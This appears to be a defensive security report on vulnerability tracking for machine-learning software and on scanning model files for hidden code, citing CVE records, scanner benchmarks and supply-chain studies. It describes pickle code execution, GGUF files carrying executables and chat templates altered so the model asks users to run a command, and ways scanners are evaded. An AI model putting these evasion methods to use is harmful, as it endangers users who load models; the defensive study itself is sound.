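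Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority in the NVD to three groups of flaws: those in CISA's KEV catalogue, those in software that the US federal government uses, and those in software that counts as "critical" under a 2021 executive order. Other new records still appear in the database, but NIST doesn't schedule work to list the products they affect. It also moved the backlog from before March to this unscheduled group. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to complete a particular record, which it does as resources allow.

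The number of records has since grown even faster. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 on 13 November. CVE.ICU, another counter, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The total was about 67,000 in mid-September, and *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions a forecast of 96,000 by the end of the year. If the counts are comparable, records arrived about twice as fast between mid-September and mid-November as they did earlier in the year.

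Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. By VulnCheck's count, attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the year's flaws. That share is stable, so the number of exploited flaws is rising along with the total. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security objected to talk of an "apocalypse", partly because only a small fraction of flaws call for urgent action. Gamblin argued that CVE is a naming system, and that more names can mean people are documenting flaws they used to overlook. But matching still depends on somebody stating the affected version range correctly in each new record.

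### Are machine-learning libraries a priority for the NVD?

Machine-learning libraries might fall outside the three priority groups because many are young open-source projects and an entry in the KEV catalogue requires evidence of an attack. Three llama.cpp records from 2026 provide a first, very limited test of this.

CVE-2026-34159 was published on 1 April, two weeks before the policy change. NIST's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* (2026), last modified on 3 April, has no product list and no CVSS 4.0 severity score, although Enginsight's *CVE-2026-34159* lists a NIST score of 9.8 under the older CVSS 3.1. Because the NIST page predates the new policy, it provides little evidence about the policy's effects.

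The other two records, both from August, support the claim. CVE-2026-78148 and the flaw described in Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) both had the NVD status "Deferred". Booth had announced that "Not Scheduled" would replace that label, so Intruder may be using an old name, but either label means that the NVD does not plan to complete the record soon.

There may be exceptions among other libraries. The vendors in 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*, a list of exploited flaws, include BerriAI. It makes LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many model services. The NVD would prioritize the listed flaw if it is in CISA's catalogue, but the tracker also includes exploited flaws from elsewhere. The NVD would also prioritize software used by the government, which could include widely used frameworks. So the claim holds for the recent llama.cpp records but is unproven for machine-learning libraries in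 general.

CISA's additions to some records don't necessarily fill this gap. For CVE-2026-34159, CISA added that a demonstration of the attack exists, that an attacker could automate it, and that success would give total control. This helps a team decide how urgently to act once it knows it has the flaw, but CISA added no product name or version range that would help a scanner detect it.

### Package databases as an alternative

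The NVD's cutback in product data has a limited effect on many users, because OSV and GitHub publish package names and version ranges independently. GitHub published its entry for the urllib3 flaw days before the NVD added a product name. A team whose components come from PyPI and whose scanner uses package URLs could lose the NVD's product lists with little change in its results.

Recent machine-learning flaws also appear in these channels. On 26 November OffSeq (2026), which tracks security threats, published a notice about a flaw in LMDeploy, an inference server available from PyPI. The flaw has a GitHub advisory number and a clear version range. An advisory number alone doesn't guarantee a match, because GitHub's database includes entries that its staff haven't reviewed. These entries may not be linked to any package, and Dependabot raises no alerts for them.

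The alternative works less well for software outside the package collections, such as llama.cpp, which people often download as a finished program or compile from source. For such projects, OSV has to convert the CVE record into a list of builds, so mistakes in the record carry over into OSV, as happened with CVE-2026-43630. That record also shows that a CPE need not come from the NVD, because an authority such as VulnCheck can include one when it publishes a CVE record. GitHub did not include one for CVE-2026-34159. It gave the range as the text "< b8492", which a scanner must first parse.

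### Attempts to improve the data

On 22 September 2026, CISA published a framework for the "quality era" of the CVE Program. According to Mascellino, it divides quality into four areas: governance, participation, technical infrastructure, and record content. The proposed measures for content are the share of records that meet defined criteria and how often records need correction after publication. The second measure would include cases like CVE-2026-43630. CISA set no targets or deadlines for improvement.

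Rising volume also creates pressure to group several flaws in one record. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August describe a numbering authority that had done this to save work. Board members were concerned because security tools rely on each flaw having its own record. If one record covers two flaws that were fixed in different versions, a scanner can't tell which remains after an update. Participants generally agreed that the programme should reinforce its rule of one record per flaw.

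At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat, which builds products from other people's code, said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in an open-source project with the products that contain it. Clearing the resulting false alarms takes manual work. Olandt recommended putting package URLs for the original source project into SBOMs and searching for those URLs directly. An SBOM for llama-cpp-python could then point to llama.cpp, although someone would still have to record the build.

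Suppliers can also link vulnerability records to their products themselves. The CVE Program lets approved organisations, called Authorized Data Publishers, add information to records issued by others, and it named CISA as the first. A pilot extends this role to suppliers. Under the plan in the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, a supplier can add a section to a record explaining how a flaw in an upstream component, meaning one taken from another project, affects its products. For example, the maker of a product that contains llama.cpp could list the product's name and affected versions in the record for a llama.cpp flaw. A customer's scanner could then match that record without knowing which build of llama.cpp the product contains.

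Siemens had argued for such a scheme before it began in April 2026, according to *Missing Authentication Vulnerability in Node-RED on SIMATIC IoT2050 with Industrial OS*, the company's notice about an industrial computer that runs third-party software. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) gives April to July as the pilot period. Only suppliers that are already CVE Numbering Authorities can take part, and the Board planned to start with three to five of them. That suits a company like Siemens, which has a security team to write the entries. A small project that bundles llama.cpp would first have to become a numbering authority. Scanner developers would also have to add support for the new sections before customers could receive alerts based on them.

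## Known flaws in machine-learning libraries and inference servers

Scanning and updating work best on the ordinary software around a model. A library from PyPI has a name and version numbers, and its maintainers can usually replace a flawed release with a repaired one. For example, VulnCheck's advisory *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* names an inference server's package, `lmdeploy`, and lists the affected versions as 0.9.2 up to but not including 0.16.0. That is enough information for a scanner to raise an alert and for an update tool to propose 0.16.0.

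Two studies give an idea of how well projects keep up with such fixes.

### A study of 52 language-model repositories

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the public code of 52 open-source language models. They read the import statements and found that the projects used 482 packages, 94 of which are part of Python itself. They found 890 recorded flaws for these packages in a database run by the security company Snyk.

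The total of 890 flaws covers the packages' whole history, so no single project contains anywhere near that many. Three packages account for 632 of the flaws: TensorFlow (a framework similar to PyTorch), Django (for websites) and Ansible (for managing servers).

Liu and colleagues checked the versions listed in the projects' dependency files and found at least one vulnerable version in 25 of 33 repositories (75.8%), though elsewhere the paper gives the number of repositories with such a file as 30. They counted a loose requirement as vulnerable if any version it allowed had a known flaw. A line such as `torch>=2.4` would count, even though a fresh installation normally fetches a current release. Of the exact versions, which are easier to interpret, 19.8% were vulnerable. The check covered only the packages named in the files, and transitive dependencies would add more flaws.

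Half of the 890 flaws had been in released versions for more than 56.2 months before anyone disclosed them. In an earlier study of Python packages in general, the median was 39 months. TensorFlow's large share of the 890 flaws weakens this comparison, since a single TensorFlow release fixed 117 of them. A scanner can't report a flaw before someone discloses it, however good the scanner's inventory is.

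Once a flaw is public, the repair is usually simple. Liu and colleagues searched the repositories for accepted changes that fixed a security problem and found 100, of which 79 updated a dependency to a newer version. The median update came 11 days after the fixed version was released, and the slowest took 502 days.

All 100 changes came from nine of the 52 repositories. The search used keywords such as "security" and "CVE", so it would have missed a routine update that happened to remove a flaw. Even so, the 11-day median describes projects whose maintainers were paying attention, and many of the other 43 may have had no maintainer.

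### Fifty advisories for applications and inference frameworks

*Security in the Wild*, by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, examines 50 advisories about flaws in language-model software, published on GitHub up to June 2025. Of these, 21 concern ten applications, such as chat interfaces, and 29 concern three frameworks for running models: llama.cpp, vLLM and Amazon's SageMaker Python SDK.

The applications mostly had the usual website flaws. The most common, with six advisories, was server-side request forgery, where attackers make the server fetch an address they choose. In the frameworks, ten flaws let attackers put the server out of service and seven let them run code on it. Security teams know all these types from other software, and the usual advisory format can describe most of them.

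The time between the first affected release and the fixed one averaged 234 days for applications and 504 days for frameworks. These figures include the time before anyone knew of the flaw, so they don't measure how quickly maintainers reacted. For 14 framework flaws with no stated starting version, Gomez-Rangel and colleagues assumed the flaw had existed since the project's first release. The longest period, 2,340 days, must be from the SageMaker SDK, since llama.cpp and vLLM first appeared in 2023.

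Four of the 50 flaws had no patch. One was vLLM's CVE-2025-30165, from the ShadowMQ case. Oligo Security had counted it as fixed because vLLM had switched to a safe engine by default. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues counted it as unpatched because the maintainers had declined to repair the old engine, which few people still used. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither can be recorded as a version range because the same release is safe with one engine and vulnerable with the other.

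### PyTorch's safe loading mode

PyTorch opens saved models with `torch.load`, which uses pickle. To stop malicious files from running code, PyTorch offered a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, which permits only the operations needed to rebuild a model's weights. PyTorch's developers recommended this mode for files from untrusted sources.

CVE-2025-32434 was a flaw in that mode. Liu and colleagues note that a specially made file could still run code in versions up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6.0 fixed the problem and was already available when the flaw became public in April 2025.

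Scanners can detect this flaw easily, although version labels such as `+cu124` can cause trouble when a range ends at 2.5.1. Every user gets the same alert, but the risk varies considerably. Teams that loaded only their own models faced little risk, while those that downloaded models from strangers and trusted the restricted mode to make this safe may have had no other protection.

### The llama.cpp RPC server

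The llama.cpp flaw of November 2026, CVE-2026-137567, is in the remote procedure call (RPC) server, an optional program that lets one computer do part of a model's calculations for another. Anyone able to connect to a vulnerable server could crash it or run code on it without logging in. ThreatRoundup gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 and reports no public attack code and no entry in CISA's KEV catalogue as of 26 November.

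The update is straightforward once a scanner can read llama.cpp's build names. However, many people run llama.cpp on one computer and never start the RPC server. They get the same critical alert as someone who has ignored the project's documentation and opened the server to a network.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway to outside model services and stores an organisation's keys for those services. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) describes two flaws that the security company Check Point found in it. The first, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing permission check that let any user with an account change the gateway's configuration, which could lead to a full takeover. The second, CVE-2026-59823, could reveal the stored keys. Both were programming mistakes, unlike the malicious code in the compromised LiteLLM release.

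Version 1.83.9 fixes both flaws, but it doesn't protect keys that were already stolen. Check Point advises replacing the keys as well if there is any sign that an intruder got in before the update.

Attackers have used at least one LiteLLM flaw. According to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), a LiteLLM flaw was among seven that CISA added to KEV by early September. The NVD gives priority to flaws in KEV, so this one is an exception to its neglect of recent llama.cpp records. Palmer reports no attacks using the two flaws from Check Point, so a team should search KEV by CVE number, not product name.

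### LMCache, a flaw disclosed without a fix

LMCache speeds up inference servers such as vLLM by storing intermediate results for reuse. In one mode, it runs as a separate server that several vLLM processes share. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) describes a flaw in that mode, CVE-2026-105192. The server accepted messages without a login and loaded part of each one with Python's pickle module, so a single message could run an attacker's code. In LMCache's official container images, the code would run as root, the account with full privileges.

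The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October 2026. It affected every version from 0.3.9 through the latest stable release, 0.5.5, as well as the test versions of 0.5.6. A scanner could raise an alert, but Dependabot would have had no fixed version to propose. JFrog advised operators to make the server's port reachable only from the local machine or a trusted network. A firewall reduces the risk, but an attacker can still exploit the flaw from any machine the firewall lets through.

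OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a record published on 16 October, lists 0.5.6 as the first safe version of LMCache. That version no longer uses pickle for these messages, and its example deployments accept connections only from the same machine. It also changes the message format, so operators should probably update the cache server and the processes that use it at the same time.

A scanner that applies Python's rule for requirements would still miss the vulnerable test versions of 0.5.6, just as it would miss the PyTorch development build in the last section.

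LMCache's other flaws may be harder to detect. vuln.today's *Lmcache*, a page of the project's CVE records, lists four more from 7 October, including one rated 9.3 that lets an attacker run commands without logging in. The page marks CVE-2026-105192 as patched and links it to PyPI, but does neither for these four. If the package databases haven't linked them either, a scanner that relies on package URLs could report version 0.5.5 as free of all four.

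### Behaviour that maintainers consider intended

Ray, a system for running Python programs across many computers, accepts jobs containing code to run over the network. In the versions named in CVE-2023-48022, 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, anyone who could reach the service could submit a job without logging in. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputes the CVE record. It said that this was not a vulnerability, because its documentation tells users to run Ray only inside a tightly controlled network.

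The CVE record for the Ray flaw is labeled "disputed". Oligo Security reported in March 2024 that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray servers since September 2023. It also found that some vulnerability databases had omitted the flaw because of the dispute, so scanners that used them raised no alert. Other scanners reported it, since the record was public and had a severity score of 9.8.

Anyscale's argument was reasonable, because Ray is designed to run submitted code. But people whose servers were open to the internet needed a warning, which an alert marked "disputed by the maker" would have given them. The two version numbers in the record would not have helped much, because later releases accepted jobs in the same way. Ray now has a login token, but it protects only users who turn it on.

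PyTorch's developers made a similar decision about a function that helps machines find each other. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 567*, a record for vLLM, explains that the function accepted connections on every network interface, even when a program gave it one private address. PyTorch's developers called this intentional, so vLLM's developers added a workaround to their code. Other programs that use the function may have the same problem, but a scanner won't find it in them by using the vLLM record.

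Maintainers can also close a flaw by turning off the affected feature. vLLM's maintainers did this for CVE-2025-62164, which affected a feature for sending prompts as numbers instead of text. In January 2026, a second advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), called the fix insufficient because an attacker could still take the server out of service if an operator turned the feature back on.

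### Ranking by known exploitation

A scan often returns more alerts than a team can handle at once, so the team must decide which flaws to fix first. Severity scores are a poor guide by themselves because they don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw.

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws. According to Cornelißen, the estimate rests on VulnCheck's own catalogue of exploited flaws, which had 1,363 entries for 2026. It includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and it may rise for this year's flaws because attackers have not had long to use the newest ones. In the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The 1.4% estimate covers all kinds of software, and the share for machine-learning libraries could be quite different.

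In 2021, CISA started its KEV catalogue and ordered US federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates (SecurityWeek, *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*). A new order replaced the 2021 order in June 2026. CISA (2026) says the deadline now depends on whether the flaw is in KEV, whether the affected machine is exposed to the public, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives.

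CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes all 16 combinations in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. In this table, "check" means the agency must also look for signs of a break-in, and "next upgrade" means the fix can wait for the machine's next major upgrade or rebuild.

| Attack | Not in KEV, not exposed | Not in KEV, exposed | In KEV, not exposed | In KEV, exposed |
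|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not automatable, partial control | Next upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Automatable, partial control | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not automatable, total control | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Automatable, total control | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |

The LMCache flaw gives an attacker total control of the software, and vuln.today does not report it as in KEV. If an attacker can automate the attack, an agency has three days to fix a server exposed to the internet and 60 days to fix one that isn't. A scanner that checks only the package and its version can't determine which deadline applies.

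Someone also has to judge whether attackers can automate the exploitation of each flaw and how much control it would give them. In *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, Garrity reports that CISA had done this for only 45.8% of records as of June 2026. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells assessments for most of the rest.

KEV can draw attention to flaws that a severity ranking would put near the bottom. JFrog's Artifactory, a server where companies store software packages, had a flaw with a score of 5.3, which a team that patched only flaws above 7 would have ignored. Intruder's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to KEV on 27 August 2026, with a deadline two weeks later.

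The catalogue's weakness is that it lists a flaw only after an attack. Someone has to notice the attack, identify the flaw and report it, which may take longer for a new inference server than for a common firewall. Cornelißen cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that when demonstration code was public, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of its release. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the median update came 11 days after the fixed version was released, which would be too late if demonstration code appeared along with the fix.

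### Ranking by predicted exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to rank flaws before attacks happen, by estimating the probability that someone will exploit each flaw within the next 30 days. Its statistical model compares each flaw with past ones, using information such as the type of flaw, the vendor and whether attack code is public. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores and updates them daily.

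Vuln.today gives the LMCache flaw with a severity of 9.8 an EPSS score of 0.7%. Another LMCache flaw, with a severity of 9.3, has an EPSS score of 0.8%. Severity and EPSS therefore rank the two flaws in opposite order, although a difference of 0.1 percentage points means little. EPSS is more useful for separating flaws with scores of 40% or 90% from the many near zero.

Even if each alert has a low score of 0.7%, a team with 200 of them should expect attackers somewhere in the world to use one or two of those flaws within the month (200 × 0.007 = 1.4). The score doesn't account for whether the team's own server is open to the internet. The model is also trained on recorded attacks, and it probably has little data on specialised software such as LMCache, because few companies watch for attacks on a cache server that most of their customers don't run.

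EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, whereas VulnCheck's 1.4% estimate is based on flaws they have already exploited. An EPSS score of 0.7% therefore does not mean that a flaw is half as dangerous as the average.

### VEX statements from suppliers

A flaw has the same KEV status and EPSS score for everyone, but a VEX statement covers whether it affects one particular product. The supplier states that the product is affected, is not affected, contains a fix, or is still under investigation. A supplier who states "not affected" should also give a reason, such as that the product doesn't include the vulnerable code or never runs it. A scanner that reads the statement can then drop the alert.

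Chainguard, a company that sells container images with few known flaws, publishes security notices for its LMCache package. *CGA-c697-gf75-m4jf* concerns aiohttp, a Python library for web requests. The package already had a fixed copy of aiohttp, but it also included Ray, which brought an older copy, and one part of Ray loaded the older copy first. Chainguard therefore listed the flaw as waiting for a fix from Ray's developers, and later as fixed in version 0.5.3-r0 of its package. Someone who checked only the main copy would have closed the alert too early.

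This work takes time. Chainguard's *CGA-g9r2-38f7-5w2r* lists a vLLM flaw rated 7.5 in the same package as "under investigation", which doesn't help a customer decide anything. A company that assembles its own stack from PyPI packages has no supplier to write such statements for the whole product, so it has to investigate each flaw itself. The statements also help only if the scanner uses them, and most of the scanners that Rosso and colleagues tested did not.

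### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis checks whether an attacker's input can reach the flawed code in a given installation. Usually, a tool starts with a call graph, a map of which functions in a program call which others, and searches it for a path from the places where the program receives input to the flawed function. If there is no path, the team can defer the alert. Neither of the two studies above did this for the flaws it counted, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a project may never call the vulnerable part of a package.

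Python makes the call graph hard to draw, because a program can choose functions by name while it is running. For example:

```python
module = importlib.import_module(settings["backend"])
handler = getattr(module, request.action)
handler(request.data)
```

The first line loads the module named in the settings, and the second picks the function named in the request. A tool that reads only this code can't tell which function the third line will call. It can assume the line could call any function, which makes almost every flaw look reachable, or it can ignore the call and possibly miss a real attack. Inference servers use code like this at startup to select a model architecture or type of hardware. With pickle, the function names can come from the attacker's data.

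A call graph of Python code stops where the program calls compiled code. When a Python program multiplies two matrices with PyTorch, for example, PyTorch selects a kernel, a compiled routine for one calculation, based on the chip, the number format and other factors. To trace the call further, a tool needs a second graph for the C++ and GPU code and a way to join the two. PyXSieve made such connections for libraries bundled in Python packages, but a path from a package to a vulnerable library doesn't show that a request from an untrusted user could trigger the flaw.

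For optional network services, the code may not show whether an installation is vulnerable. The table below compares three installations of LMCache 0.5.5, using details from The Hacker News.

| How LMCache runs | Scanner's result | Who can reach the flaw over the network |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a single vLLM process | Alert | Nobody, because the port is closed |
| As a separate server with default settings | Alert | Programs on the same machine |
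| As a separate server, set up like the project's Kubernetes example | Alert | Any machine that can connect to it |

All three rows involve the same package and differ only in a command or a configuration file, which may be in another repository or managed by another team. The same article mentions a flaw in vLLM, CVE-2026-105756, that can crash the server only if vLLM uses LMCache in its separate-server mode. A tool that analysed vLLM alone could not determine whether that flaw mattered.

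Some tools avoid these difficulties by watching a running program and recording which libraries and functions it uses. This handles names chosen at run time and shows which services are running. But the tools miss any code that doesn't run while they are watching. For example, the code that unpacks a compressed response may not run during that time, even though an attacker would need to trigger it only once.

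For a flaw such as the one in LMCache, it is often quicker to check which ports the machine has open and who can connect to them. The result applies only to the current configuration, so the team has to repeat the check after any change to the deployment, such as spreading the cache over a second machine.

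## Scanning model files for hidden code

The flaws in PyTorch, llama.cpp and LMCache were mistakes in the software around a model. A model file can itself contain code, which an attacker may have put there to run on the machine of anyone who opens the file. Such a file usually has no database record, so a model scanner has to read the file itself.

### Pickle and safetensors

When a program opens a pickle file, Python carries out its instructions in order. These four rebuild an empty ordered dictionary, the structure PyTorch often uses to hold a model's weights:

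```text
GLOBAL       collections OrderedDict    fetch the class OrderedDict
EMPTY_TUPLE                             prepare an empty list of arguments
REDUCE                                  call the class with those arguments
STOP                                    return the result
```

`GLOBAL` can fetch almost any function or class installed on the machine, and `REDUCE` calls it. If the file names a function that runs operating-system commands, Python will run the attacker's command while it loads the model. Loading the file can still produce a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

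Pickle allows this because complicated objects often need a function to rebuild them. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a class that calls its own function to read weights from a separate file.

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, has no instructions for calling functions. Its header has an entry for each block of numbers, like this one:

```json
{"layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [4096, 4096],
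                   "data_offsets": [0, 33554432]}}
```

The header entry for a block gives its name, number format, dimensions and position. A block of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes up exactly 33,554,432 bytes. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader rejects a file if the blocks listed in the header don't fill it exactly, which leaves no room for extra data at the end.

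GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, also stores data instead of Python instructions, but its loaders ignore anything after the last block. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads in total. In two of them, the attacker had added a Windows program to the end of the file. Loading the model did not start the program. The attacker had also changed the chat template, a small script that formats the conversation before the model reads it, so that the model's replies would include a request for the user to run a command that started the program.

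### How a model scanner works

A scanner first has to find the pickle data. A PyTorch file is usually a ZIP archive with a pickle file inside, and other libraries use different archive formats or compression. The scanner then lists the pickle's instructions without running them and notes which functions and classes they fetch. It compares those names with a list of forbidden functions, a list of allowed ones, or both, and reports any that look dangerous.

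Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models, including the open-source PickleScan, and displays the most severe label any of them gives, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

A list of forbidden functions is never complete, because Python and its machine-learning libraries contain many functions that can run other code indirectly. When Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan, which uses such a list, it missed nine of 84 malicious files. Five used functions that weren't on the list. Three loaded their harmful part from elsewhere while running, so it wasn't among the instructions ModelScan read. ModelScan stopped reading the ninth file too early.

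Scanning with a list of allowed functions catches more attacks but also blocks legitimate models, because specialised libraries often need their own classes to rebuild a model. Fickling, a scanner with a very short default list, flags nearly every real model.

Some functions don't belong on either list. Python's `getattr` looks up part of an object by name. The popular YOLO image-recognition models use it to find one of their own functions, but an attacker could use it to find a dangerous one. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 files from popular repositories that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". All 21 were harmless, and most were YOLO models that used `getattr` in the normal way.

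### How often scanners are wrong

Kellas and colleagues published their test collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. Ali and Case ran several scanners on it in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026). Qin and colleagues expanded the collection to 92 malicious and 959 harmless files.

| Scanner | Missed (Ali and Case) | False alarms (Ali and Case) | Missed (Qin and colleagues) | False alarms (Qin and colleagues) |
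|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 10.7% | 6.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 6.0% | 6.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 97.6% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.5% |

The right-hand columns leave out files that a scanner couldn't process, about a fifth of the collection for ModelScan. The two studies also disagree sharply in places. Ali and Case say Fickling missed so many files because it could not read PyTorch's archives, a problem Qin and colleagues mostly did not have. Qin and colleagues' totals imply that PickleScan raised about 95 false alarms on the harmless files that both teams tested, while Ali and Case counted 16. Qin and colleagues probably counted warnings about unfamiliar functions as alarms and Ali and Case did not.

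Malicious files are much rarer on Hugging Face than in these collections, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 models, and the scanners flagged 565 in total. Only eight of those were malicious, so about 99% of the alerts were false. A team that investigates 70 false alarms for each real one will probably start to ignore the alerts.

Both teams built scanners to reduce this problem. DITTO, by Qin and colleagues, follows the pickle instructions without running the risky ones, then gives a language model a summary of how the file uses each suspicious function. It caught all 92 malicious files and had a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. Even at that rate, it would raise about 70 false alarms on a sample like Ali and Case's, alongside eight real ones.

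DITTO's results also depend on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 malicious files, most of them demonstrations that did no real harm. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also try to mislead the language model with text hidden in the file, though DITTO withstood one such attempt in a preliminary test.

Ali and Case's ModelShield loads and runs the model on an isolated machine and monitors its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. For example, reading a private key and then sending data over the network would trigger an alert. ModelShield doesn't need a list of functions, because the same theft produces much the same system calls whichever function starts it. It raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files, and half of its scans took 12.3 seconds or less.

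ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. Of these, 23 ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message, and nine needed Windows or a Python package that wasn't installed. One had been labelled malicious by mistake. ModelShield could also miss code that waits for a certain date or input, since it monitors only what happens during the test.

In spring 2026, ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected 29% of the 41, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield because it includes only models that ModelShield found. Of the eight malicious models in the 10,000-model sample, which the other scanners had flagged, ModelShield found five.

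### Flaws in the scanners

A scanner and a machine-learning library can read the same file differently. If the library finds pickle data in a place the scanner doesn't check, the scanner will miss code that the library runs. Qin and colleagues tried seven published examples of this kind, and ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling could not process any of them.

File names can cause the same problem. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* describes a test in which researchers uploaded one malicious pickle to Hugging Face under several names. PickleScan flagged it when the name ended in `.pkl` or `.pt`, but reported "not a pickle" for some other endings.

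When a scanner cannot read a file, the result is easy to mistake for a clean scan. A cautious team would block unreadable files, even though this also blocks harmless files in unusual formats. The scanner's maintainers can at least fix its flaws in a new version, as with any ordinary software.

### What to do after an alert

The alert for urllib3 listed a package, a range of affected versions and a fixed version. An alert for a malicious model file often has none of these. There may be no safe earlier version or repaired later version, because the publisher intended the harm.

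The most reliable way to identify the file is by its hash. An organisation that has recorded the hashes of its model files, for example in an AI-BOM, can search for copies on all its servers. But a hash matches only exact copies, so an attacker can evade the search by changing one byte and uploading the file again under a new name.

A clean scan also covers only one revision of a model. The attacker behind the two GGUF models with hidden programs changed their chat templates after uploading them. Anyone who downloads a new revision has to scan it again.

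The remedy is to remove the file or convert it. Converting a pickle file means loading it on an isolated machine, or with a loader that blocks dangerous functions, and saving only the weights as safetensors. Conversion makes sense for a useful model in a risky format, but not for a file that contains no real model, like one that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face. Its description implied about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes and gave an attacker control of the machine that loaded it. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads.

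If a server has loaded a malicious file, the team should treat this as a break-in and replace the server's keys and passwords, as with the LiteLLM flaws.

### Where flagged models are used

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied what happens to models after a scanner flags them. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models listed in Insights DB, a database run by the security company Protect AI. Most of the flagged models they examined closely had pickle-type problems, and others had unsafe operations that run when the model is used. They then searched for the models' names in public code on GitHub and in Hugging Face's records.

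| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 | 419 derived models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Public demonstration apps on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 apps |

The most mentioned model is a tiny one that Hugging Face publishes for testing software. The second is a sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. It appeared in 449 repositories and 82 apps, and had 24 fine-tuned derivatives, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

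Nguyen and colleagues also examined how programs use the flagged models. They converted 1,156 Python files, excluding tests, into graphs that show how data moves through the code. They then searched the graphs for the most common patterns involving a flagged model's name. In some patterns, the code passed the name directly to a loading function, while in others it passed the name through a variable or another function first, or loaded the model only under a certain condition.

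None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin. Their conditions covered practical matters, such as whether the file had already been downloaded. This is good evidence that hash and origin checks are uncommon, but the method is designed to find frequent patterns and could miss rare ones. It would also miss a check that a company runs elsewhere, such as when it copies a model to its own server.

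Nguyen and colleagues found 533 places where code loaded a model flagged for a pickle-type problem without a safeguard. In 272, the loading function had no safeguard to turn on, and in the other 261, the programmer had left it out or turned it off. The count of 261 may be too high because it includes calls to `torch.load` that don't set `weights_only`, which PyTorch has turned on by default since version 2.6.

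The study's main limitation is that it treats a model as flagged if one database lists it. The flagged model with the most derivatives is Ultralytics/YOLO11, which accounts for 100 of the 419. Qin and colleagues judged this model harmless because it uses `getattr` to find one of its own functions. The study therefore shows how widely people use models that carry a warning, but not how many of those models are dangerous. A mention of a model in code also doesn't prove that anyone runs that code.

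However many models are dangerous, warnings about them don't reach their users. Nguyen and colleagues found no alert system for models equivalent to Dependabot's. Hugging Face recommends that developers specify an exact revision of a model, but doesn't require it.

### Safer loading defaults

PyTorch's restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, relies on a short list of allowed functions. Kellas and colleagues found that it blocked all 84 malicious files in their collection, though it also blocked 95 of the 252 harmless ones.

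All 95 came from four of the 16 libraries in the collection: flair, PyAnnote and two generations of YOLO. The restricted mode blocked every model from these four and none from the other 12. Most users can therefore keep the safer default without losing access to their models, but users of those four libraries can't load theirs unless someone allows more functions or turns the restriction off. The flair developers turned it off in their library's code, so their users lost the protection without making that decision themselves.

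PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list for each library by analysing that library's source code. It also blocked every malicious file, and it loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, compared with 157 for PyTorch's mode. It still rejected most YOLO models.

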